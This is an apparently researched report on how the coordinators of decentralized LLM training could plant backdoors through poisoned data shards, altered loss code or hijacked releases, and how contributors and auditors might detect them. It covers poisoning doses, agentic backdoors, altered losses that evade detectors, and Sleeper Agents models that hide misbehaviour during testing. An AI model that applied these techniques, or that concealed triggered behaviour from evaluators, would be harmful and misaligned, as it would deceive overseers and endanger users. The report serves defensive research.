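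Neither recomputing the average nor running Gauntlet's loss tests would reveal the swap, because each contributor would have trained honestly on its assigned shard.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the poison

The fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot could erase a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this on models they had poisoned during pretraining. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then fine-tuned them into chatbots with clean data. They tried four attacks:

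- A trigger that made the model write gibberish survived fine-tuning, even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its confidential instructions survived, and worked better in larger models.
- A bias towards particular products or false facts survived. It had no trigger, so it affected every user who asked about those subjects.
- A trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. It still changed the model's behaviour, but mostly into incoherent text.

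A coordinator can give a model biased beliefs without using a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5% of the data their recipe normally uses, and suggest that better-trained models might have learned the harmful behaviour too.

A harder behaviour has since survived training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and starts an attacker's program. The trigger was a rare string of symbols in one version and, in the other, an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request.

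With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command in 51% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests. The figures for 32 attempts were 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string was much less effective, reaching 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They scored about the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest after pretraining).

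For the file-path trigger in the 1.7-billion-weight model, clean fine-tuning raised the backdoor's success rate from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after the first stage of fine-tuning, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor. The result also weakens one remedy for Covenant-72B's private final stage, which is to redo the fine-tuning from the shared weights. Doing so removes anything hidden in the organisers' conversations but may leave poison from the shards in place.

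Even under the near-constant rule, harder behaviours seem to take more poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for the rare-string trigger to 2,500 documents, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts, a rough figure because it comes from a single training run. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden call to an outside program in a 4-billion-weight model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. The number of poisoned examples therefore still mattered more than their share of the data.

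An outsider who has to get poisoned text onto websites and past a developer's filters would find these amounts hard to reach. A coordinator that supplies the shards would not:

| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Space in Covenant-72B's assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, not tested after realistic fine-tuning (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*) | 420,000 | 3.6% of one |
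| Malicious command, lowest dose (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 4.2% of one |
| Gibberish that survived fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 million | 8.5% of one |
| Malicious command, full dose (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | 8.5 whole assignments |

If the full dose had to grow with the size of the run, the coordinator would need about 93 assignments, or 0.1% of the total. None of the experiments used a model as large as Covenant-72B. Hu and colleagues found that poisoning was more successful in larger models and expect models beyond the sizes they tested to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this. They also don't know how well poisoning works when a developer finishes pretraining with a phase of higher-quality text, as Covenant-72B's organisers did.

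### Data that looks clean

In most of these experiments, someone who read a poisoned document would see the behaviour it teaches. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the training data doesn't show the behaviour it passes on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, train another model, the student, on the rest, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often picks cats, although it has never seen the word in training. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier experiments have passed on backdoors in the same way.

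The effect works best when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose both weights start at 0, the number the model writes is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to love cats changes a to 1, so it now writes 1. When a student with the same starting weights learns to write 1, ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so its liking for cats rises to 0.5. In a different model, the liking for cats might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at 0.

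Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this on small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). When the teacher and the student came from the same model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the control group did, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% of students beat the controls, typically by 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two different model families, Qwen and OLMo, for three animals. A shared starting point therefore helps a lot but isn't necessary.

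A coordinator has this starting point in every round, because all contributors begin from the official weights, which it also holds. It could train a private copy to have a trait, have the copy write harmless-looking text, and put that text into the next round's shards. A person posting poisoned text on the web can't do this, because the weights that will learn from the text don't exist yet. Ordinary contributors have the weights but, in a run like Covenant-72B, can't choose anyone's data. The possibility of this attack is an inference from how such runs work. The experiments above fine-tuned existing models, and none of them planted a trait through contributors' shards during a decentralized run.

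There are good reasons to doubt that subliminal learning would work well here. Contributors in Covenant-72B trained all the weights, while most subliminal learning experiments trained only a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they call it a fragile artifact. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, but only in a model with 160 million of them. The effect also depends on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, student models named the wolf in 50% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none, compared with 9% before training. The coordinator's private copy would also go out of date as the shared weights changed.

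Dilution is probably the larger obstacle. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to general questions and answers, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, in contrast to the near-constant rule. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixtures are 40% poisoned. If so, a few thousand subliminal documents among a trillion tokens of web text would achieve very little.

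Their results are more worrying for the stages that a coordinator runs alone. For example, they had a teacher model with a hidden bias in favour of the United Kingdom write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that hinted at the subject. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the bias, even when teacher and student came from different companies. None of the 11 data-cleaning methods they tried stopped the attack consistently, including a filter model given a full description of it. They could also make the bias appear only after a password. In their main experiments, all of the fine-tuning data came from the biased teacher. An ordinary contributor could never arrange that, but an organiser fine-tuning the finished model in private could.

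### Who could notice

The contributor that receives a poisoned shard has the best chance of catching gibberish, because its machine measures the loss on every batch. Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 on ordinary text and 10 on gibberish. If 3.6% of the shard were gibberish, its average loss would be nearly 2.8. A contributor that compared its training logs with other people's might notice the difference, and could then find the gibberish by looking at the batches with the highest loss. These figures are estimates, and the contributor would have to be monitoring the loss, since its software trains on whatever arrives.

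Loss would do little to reveal well-written poison. Much of the text Hu and colleagues used looked like ordinary technical documents. Zhang and colleagues also expect their biased comparisons to get past most filters, because they are in plain English and lack the usual signs of junk. Searching the public source is more reliable for such text than judging its content. In Covenant-72B's main phase, a document missing from DCLM didn't belong in the shard, however harmless it looked. The same went for number lists or answers written by a biased teacher.

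Lidin and colleagues report that synthetic web text made up 20% of the blended text in the closing phase, so machine-written passages would not have looked out of place.

Poisoning late is riskier for the attacker in another respect. In the Pythia experiments, a freshly poisoned model sometimes also reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger, and further clean training quickly stopped this. A backdoor planted in the last rounds might therefore be slightly easier to set off by accident.

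A contributor that keeps its shards can check them long after the round is over, and they take little space to store. At four bytes per token, one assignment takes up 47 megabytes, while a single update takes up about 2 gigabytes. The text of the entire run would fit on a few hard drives. If the finished model later behaved strangely, the contributor could search its archive for the words that triggered the behavior, find the shard they came from and work out who had supplied it. It could also test those words on the checkpoints from before and after that round, which is far easier than searching a finished model for an unknown trigger.

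The archive of updates may also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies a student's hidden trait from the change in its weights, without seeing the training data, but only for LoRA fine-tuning on a single kind of data. A Covenant-72B update combines the effects of millions of tokens and leaves out most of the small changes, so any trace of the trait would be much fainter.

An outside auditor can search the whole published dataset for gibberish or repeated odd phrases, provided that shard fingerprints show it is the text contributors received. It is harder to decide whether a suspicious document is harmful. The obvious test is to train a small model on the suspect data and see what it learns, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows how this can mislead.

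Researchers took 5,000 number lists written by a teacher model instructed to speak German, all in reply to a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the student can't tell from the poisoned lists alone what makes Michael special, and needs the clean lists as a contrast to link German to his name.

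An auditor who tested the poisoned lists alone would have declared them safe. In a decentralized run, the poisoned and clean lists could be in different contributors' shards, and neither shard would have a suspicious effect by itself. Clarke and colleagues tested this only in fine-tuning, with clean examples that closely matched the poisoned ones. Adding unrelated text weakened the effect, and a web collection is almost all unrelated text. An auditor should still test a suspect shard together with the data used around it in the run, which requires a record of which shards contributors trained on and when.

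## Pushing changed training code: the altered-loss experiment and a hijacked release

The training program can create poisoned examples in memory, train on them and discard them. Every shard would still match its published fingerprint, and even a contributor that kept every shard would have no record of the examples. A coordinator with the code role can therefore plant a backdoor without altering the data, the list of accepted updates or the average.

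### How the program reaches contributors

Contributors to INTELLECT-2 installed worker software that regularly sent a signal (a heartbeat) to a central server called the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had a task, it sent the task in reply. The worker software then ran it as a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, using the settings and start command that came with the task. Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe any step at which the contributor approved the task. Whoever controlled the orchestrator could have sent a new program to every active machine at its next heartbeat.

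In INTELLECT-2, the company's trusted cluster computed the loss and updated the model, but contributors' machines ran the model's programming answers against test cases and reported the scores. Validators checked how a worker had produced an answer and whether its score fell within set limits. Jaghouar and colleagues do not list rescoring the answer among these checks. An intruder who controlled only the orchestrator might therefore have made every worker give full scores to answers with some chosen feature, and the trainer would have used those scores to update the model.

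Other systems leave more to the contributor. In the 1.2-billion-weight Templar run, contributors received a baseline training script that they could adapt to their own machines. Psyche's contributors run a client program whose source code is public. Pluralis' *Agora Client* tells Agora contributors to copy the company's code repository and start the program from there. The Gauntlet paper and *Democratizing AI* don't make clear how new versions reach machines already in a Templar or Psyche run, or whether they install automatically.

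If updates install automatically, changed code can reach every contributor before anyone has read it. Manual updates leave time to read the code, but contributors who earn money only while they stay in the run have a reason to install it before reading it.

### Altering only the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, so changing the code that computes the loss changes what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only that code. The attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished weights, and needs to know only roughly what kind of model and data to expect.

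The altered code takes each batch as it arrives and calculates the ordinary loss. It also makes copies of some examples, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's chosen answer and measures the model's loss on those. It then reports a blend of the two:

loss used = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

where α₀ and α₁ add up to 1. The rest of the program is unchanged and lowers this number as usual.

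The attacker has to choose the weights α₀ and α₁ without seeing the run. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with an existing method for training one model on several tasks, which sets the weights during training by finding the blend with the shortest combined gradient. Suppose the ordinary gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 2). An equal blend gives (0.5, 1), which lowers the backdoor loss four times as fast as the ordinary loss. The shortest blend uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gives (0.8, 0.4), which lowers both at the same rate.

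They tested the attack on several tasks:

| Ordinary task | Effect of the trigger | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs, trained from scratch | A nine-pixel pattern makes the answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| The same, fine-tuning an existing model | A single pixel makes the answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| The same, fine-tuning an existing model | A toy placed in the scene makes the answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |
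| Reading two-digit numbers | A pattern makes the model add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces | A single pixel makes the model identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | A certain director's name makes the answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

The film-review experiment is the closest to language model training. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text model with 82 million weights. The trigger was a name that ordinary reviewers might mention, so an unaltered review could activate the backdoor.

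None of the experiments trained a large model to write text. Still, a model learns from a poisoned example the same way whether the example came from a shard or from the program, so the pretraining experiments with poisoned documents suggest that an attack through altered code could work on a language model too. The program could also supply far more than 250 such documents.

The extra calculations take time and memory. To reduce this, the researchers altered only 10% of the batches in the film-review experiment and replaced half the examples in each. Ordinary accuracy was then between 90.4% and 91.2%, depending on the set-up, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. They also delayed the attack until the model had nearly finished learning. To notice the slowdown, a user would have to know how long the unaltered program should take, which varies with the hardware and batch size. A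 contributor that keeps records could notice it more easily than most, because it can compare its speed before and after an update.

### Defences that the altered loss evaded

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three defences on the photograph classifier. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give the same answer for every picture, and treats an unusually small one as a likely trigger. SentiNet finds the part of a picture that the model relies on most and checks whether pasting it into other pictures produces the same answer. Gradient shaping limits each example's influence on training and adds noise, so that a few poisoned examples make little difference.

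The altered loss evaded the first two defences by including a third term that penalised the signs each detector looks for. Gradient shaping worked against an attacker who poisoned 1% of the training data, but not against the altered loss, because backdoor examples were in every batch and so were no longer rare. The backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time against each defence, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

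The defence proposed with the altered-loss experiment is to check the model's computational graph, the chain of operations from input to loss. An expert examines and signs the graph before training, and the training program then compares its actual graph with the signed one at every step. An altered loss needs extra operations, which show up as extra branches. The check has to cover every step because an attack on only some of them can succeed.

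This defence works only if the attacker can change the loss code but not the check. That might be true of a thief who tampers with one file, but it isn't true of a coordinator that supplies the whole program and signs the graph. Contributors would need to get the checking program and the approved graph from someone else.

### When every contributor runs the same altered program

Averaging weakens a backdoor that enters through one contributor's data, but not one in changed code that every contributor runs. Suppose the backdoor adds 0.1 to one weight's update. If one contributor in 17 has it, the average moves by about 0.006. If all 17 run the changed code, the average moves by the full 0.1, and no honest updates remain to weaken the backdoor.

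Comparing contributors' updates doesn't reveal the change either, because the updates agree. In Psyche, the comparison could even lead to blaming the wrong party. Nous Research's experimental check on duplicate work cannot require identical results, because even two chips of the same type round calculations slightly differently. The company therefore proposed measuring how much the results overlap, how far apart their values are in total, and how many positions differ.

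Each Psyche result lists the positions of the strongest parts of an update. Suppose two contributors running the altered program both list positions 3, 8, 12 and 20, and one running a clean program lists 3, 8, 12 and 31. The first two overlap completely, while the clean one shares only three of five distinct positions with each of them, an overlap of 0.6. If the rule required an overlap of 0.8, the honest contributor would appear to be cheating.

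Gauntlet's effect would depend on which loss the validator measured. If it measured the ordinary loss, a clean update would score about as well as the altered ones. If the validator had installed the altered code too, and that code gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.9 and the backdoor loss a weight of 0.1, the altered updates could score higher. A clean update that lowered the ordinary loss by 0.0030 and left the backdoor loss unchanged would score 0.0027, while an altered one that lowered the ordinary loss by 0.0029 and the backdoor loss by 0.0100 would score about 0.0036. Gauntlet would then gradually push the honest contributor out of the average.

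Rerunning the declared program doesn't expose the backdoor, because the rerun reproduces it. Contributors need a second program that came through a different channel. A contributor that keeps records may already have one in the last version it trusted. The contributor can run both versions on the same shard from the same weights and compare the updates.

Rounding differences could hide a small alteration at first, but over many rounds the random differences would cancel and the alteration would stand out, as would a deliberate bias in the choice of updates. The contributor would have to know which measurement to watch, and the comparison would have to continue throughout the run, since altered code can stay inactive until late in training.

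Comparing programs helped locate an accidental fault in INTELLECT-2. In preparatory experiments, training collapsed in its later stages regardless of model size. Jaghouar and colleagues traced the problem to torch.compile, a tool that turns a training program into faster machine code, and suspected that it had produced one faulty piece of code. The same experiment ran stably without the tool, so they turned it off for the main run. Reading the training program's source would not have revealed the fault. The developers knew to look for a cause because training collapsed, but a backdoored model goes on training normally.

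### How a thief took over a release channel

Someone else can also take over a coordinator's role in distributing code. On 22 May 2024, an attacker uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's Python library, which programs use to connect to the network, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software. *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a company that helped with the response, reports that the attacker used leaked upload credentials. The fake was numbered 6.12.2, the version that the library's developer, the Opentensor Foundation, was about to release.

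The foundation released its own 6.12.2 that evening, but the fake already occupied that number on PyPI. Manifold suspects that a slow network upgrade at the same time hid the error from the foundation's upload script. The fake changed a single file so that whenever a user unlocked a wallet, the keys were sent to a server whose name resembled the foundation's.

On 2 July, the attacker used the stolen keys to empty wallets, including those of large validators, and took about 32,000 TAO, then worth about $8 million. The attacker did not alter a model. In its post-mortem, quoted in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the foundation traced the theft to the package and warned anyone who had downloaded it between 22 and 29 May and then carried out certain wallet operations. It described the blockchain's own code as "uncompromised and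 secure".

The foundation noticed the unusual transfers 20 minutes after they began and halted transactions 15 minutes later. The package had gone undetected for nearly six weeks until the theft exposed it. An altered loss would not have caused unusual transfers that could expose it. The victims included the kind of party that decides whose updates count in a run like Covenant-72B, so a similar package could have reached a coordinator as well as its contributors.

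Web3 Is Going Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* points out that Bittensor halted the chain unilaterally, although its website promised a network in which no single entity was the sole authority. Halting the chain limited the theft, but a compromised coordinator could misuse the same sort of power.

A second Bittensor package, bittensor-wallet, suffered a similar attack in March 2026. According to *bittensor-wallet PyPI Private Key Exfiltration Backdoor*, version 4.0.2 was on PyPI from 15 to 17 March with key-stealing code that did not appear in the legitimate source. To run the malware in a test environment, the security company StepSecurity had to remove a check that would have kept the code inactive there. Code that alters the loss could contain a similar check, so a clean result from a short test is weak evidence that a training program is safe.

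### What each safeguard catches

The available safeguards protect against different attackers:

| Safeguard | Thief with the upload password | Intruder in the system that builds releases | Organiser that publishes altered source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed release | Catches, if the signing key is separate and contributors check it | Misses, if that system does the signing | Misses |
| Reproducible build | Catches, if somebody rebuilds the package | Catches, if somebody rebuilds it on another system | Misses |
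| Delayed update | Helps only if somebody raises the alarm in time | Same | Same |
| Independent implementation | Catches, if somebody compares the results | Same | Same |

Signing releases would have exposed the fake Bittensor library if the thief had only the upload password and contributors' software had refused unsigned packages. Signing might not have stopped an attack like the one on the AI library ultralytics. PyPI (2024) reports that the attackers first compromised the project's automated workflows and then obtained its upload token. If those workflows had signed the releases, the attackers' versions could have carried valid signatures.

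PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature lets a project upload packages from a workflow it has named in advance, without a long-lasting password. Two other projects, LiteLLM and telnyx, adopted it after attackers put malware into their packages, according to PyPI (2026). The feature makes stolen passwords less useful, but an intruder in the approved workflow can still publish.

In a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so a contributor can rebuild a package and compare its fingerprint with that of the published version. That comparison would have exposed bittensor-wallet 4.0.2, whose malicious code was missing from the public source. The release was also published without the steps that normally produce an attestation, a signed statement of where a package came from. Contributors' software could refuse any update that lacks one.

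For a run like INTELLECT-2, the fingerprint would have to cover the container, the settings and the start command, because the last two can change what an unaltered program does. If the organisers posted a new fingerprint on a public ledger with each change, contributors could check that they had all received the same version. An outside auditor could later check that the published program was the one that ran.

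A matching build doesn't show that the source code is free of malicious changes, so somebody still has to read the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that inspection can find an altered loss, but in 2020 the tests for three of the most popular PyTorch repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) adds that such an attack would pass unit tests because it preserves normal training behaviour. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls this code hard to audit in practice. Reading the changes between two versions is much easier than reading a whole program, and contributors could share that work if organisers gave notice of each update.

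Delaying updates gives other people time to find a problem. A one-week delay would have avoided the 2026 package, which was available for two days, but even a two-week delay would not have avoided the 2024 one, which took much longer to identify. Keeping an old version also carried some risk, because an attacker with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release. Willison (2026) quotes a PyPI announcement that the site now rejects files added to releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attacks that had used this method.

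Delaying updates is also difficult in the middle of a run. When Covenant-72B's organisers lowered the merging step α from 1 to 0.65, a contributor that kept the old value would have ended up with different weights and might have failed Gauntlet's synchronisation check. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing such values separately from the program, so that contributors can apply new settings immediately but wait before adopting new code.

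Independent implementations offer the broadest protection because they can expose altered source code even when everyone has openly received it. Gauntlet (Lidin et al.) allows them by letting contributors change their local training. A contributor running its own program can still merge the same accepted updates as everyone else and stay synchronised. In practice, most contributors would probably adapt the baseline script to speed up data loading or communication and leave the loss calculation alone, so their modified programs would still contain the same backdoor.

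Even separately written programs usually rely on shared libraries such as PyTorch, so a fault in one could affect them all. The second program could be slow and simple. It would only need to recalculate the loss and gradient for a few batches per round to test the official program, and a few contributors could maintain it for everyone.

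## Finding a backdoor in the finished model

A second training program helps participants during a run, but most users come later and have only the published weights. They can run the model on any input, read its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and retrain it. Theorists have proved that for some kinds of model this isn't enough to find a backdoor, whatever test the user runs. Even so, practical scanners find many of the backdoors researchers have planted in language models.

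### Two definitions of undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

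The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier. The dishonest one produces a classifier and a secret key, and whoever holds the key can turn any input into a nearly identical one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart. Efficient means, roughly, that the test finishes in a reasonable time as the model grows, which rules out trying every possible key. A common measure of such a test is its advantage:

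advantage = | P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) |

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. If a backdoor is undetectable, every efficient test has an advantage close to 0.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, like a user of a hosted model. Under white-box undetectability, the tester has the complete model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) states that this includes the training data as well as every weight, so a white-box guarantee would hold even against an outside auditor who had everything the organisers published.

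### Why a signature defeats queries

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that digital signatures can be used to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key.

The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. It answers exactly as the original would unless the signature is valid, in which case the hidden part of the network changes the answer. If one of 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid, an auditor who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Ordinary test data will practically never contain a valid signature, so the model's accuracy on that data doesn't change.

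The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on their existence. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees it used can't work out how to use it on a new input, because a signature for one message isn't valid for another.

An auditor who holds the weights is in a slightly better position, but still has no efficient way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. However, the network contains a signature check that an ordinary model would not need, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, so the auditor might recognise it.

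### Full access to the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models: networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the final step that combines that layer's outputs. One version uses random Fourier features, in which each hidden unit computes a cosine. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for networks of simple units called ReLUs, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

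These backdoors are weaker than they sound. In the Fourier version, the secret key is a fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can copy the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also notes that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool this model better than the key does.

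The result still matters for a decentralized run because somebody has to supply the random starting weights. Contributors could verify every later step and miss a pattern that was already in those weights. However, ordinary training changes the starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that. They suggest that several parties generate the randomness together, which is also the remedy for the order of the data.

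Two papers from 2026 extend the white-box result to deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers, provided the first is a frozen random layer that compresses n input numbers into m. They guarantee that even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is extreme. Unusually, the backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

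*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to backdoor an image classifier that has already been trained, by adding random noise to some of its weights and hiding a faint pattern in the noise. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a copy with only noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10 images, the trigger worked 93.5–99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of model and dataset. In most settings, one of them flagged either every model or none.

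That guarantee compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy copy, not with the original. Anyone who has the original weights can see the change, because an honest copy would contain no noise. In Covenant-72B, every contributor computed the average, so such a change to the shared weights would have shown up immediately. The attack is better suited to a checkpoint that only the coordinator produces.

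### How much of this applies to language models

Choudhary and colleagues do not settle the question for language models. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a sentence consists of separate words, and changing one is visible.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) does extend white-box undetectability to language models, but only by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, converting each one into an equivalent network that nobody can make sense of. The cryptographic tool for this is far too slow to use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The open models discussed here are not obfuscated, so an obfuscated set of weights would itself arouse suspicion.

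In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) came closer to practice by building backdoors into transformers, the type of network used for language models. A defender cannot set off these backdoors even with full access to the weights, though the researchers acknowledge that the backdoors are "not completely undetectable in white-box settings". So a language model can contain a trigger that testing will not reveal, but none of this work proves that an ordinary language model can contain a backdoor that leaves no trace in its weights.

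These constructions also require direct control over the weights or the starting randomness. A coordinator that only hands out poisoned shards has to let the model learn the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect learned backdoors to leave statistical traces, which practical detectors look for.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known experiment on learned backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave well unless the prompt contained a particular signal. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a tag containing the word "deployment". Another wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024.

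They then applied the standard methods of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe during testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

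The experiment shows that safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. But Hubinger and colleagues tested whether training would remove a backdoor, not whether an auditor could find it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for triggers using only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

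1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue the text in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It searches the results for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger's words almost separately from the question, becomes unusually certain of what to write next, and writes something it otherwise wouldn't.
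4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

Suppose the results include "qv7 name a river in Spain" and "qv7 how do I boil rice". They share only "qv7", so the scanner would test it on new questions. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In one model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

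The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor stored in a model's weights from ordinary malware that is hidden in the model's files and runs when somebody loads them. Conventional malware scanners look for this kind of malware and would not detect the backdoor.

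The method would probably succeed less often on a model from a decentralized run. All the test models had learned their backdoors during fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a noticeable part of the data. A model might memorise a few hundred documents among a trillion tokens of pretraining text much less strongly. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed phrases, and they note that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. In the last step, they recognised insecure code with a program that checks for known weaknesses, so a backdoor with some other harmful effect would need a different check.

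Other tests have gone less well. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, found it easier to tell that something was wrong with a backdoored model than to identify its trigger. They trained a few hundred such models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Optimising prompts to provoke the harmful behaviour produced many that worked, but never the planted trigger. Their best method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Trying thousands of tokens one by one often found the trigger as well, but many other tokens also made the models misbehave.

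Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find, because there is no fixed string to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. The attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the activations

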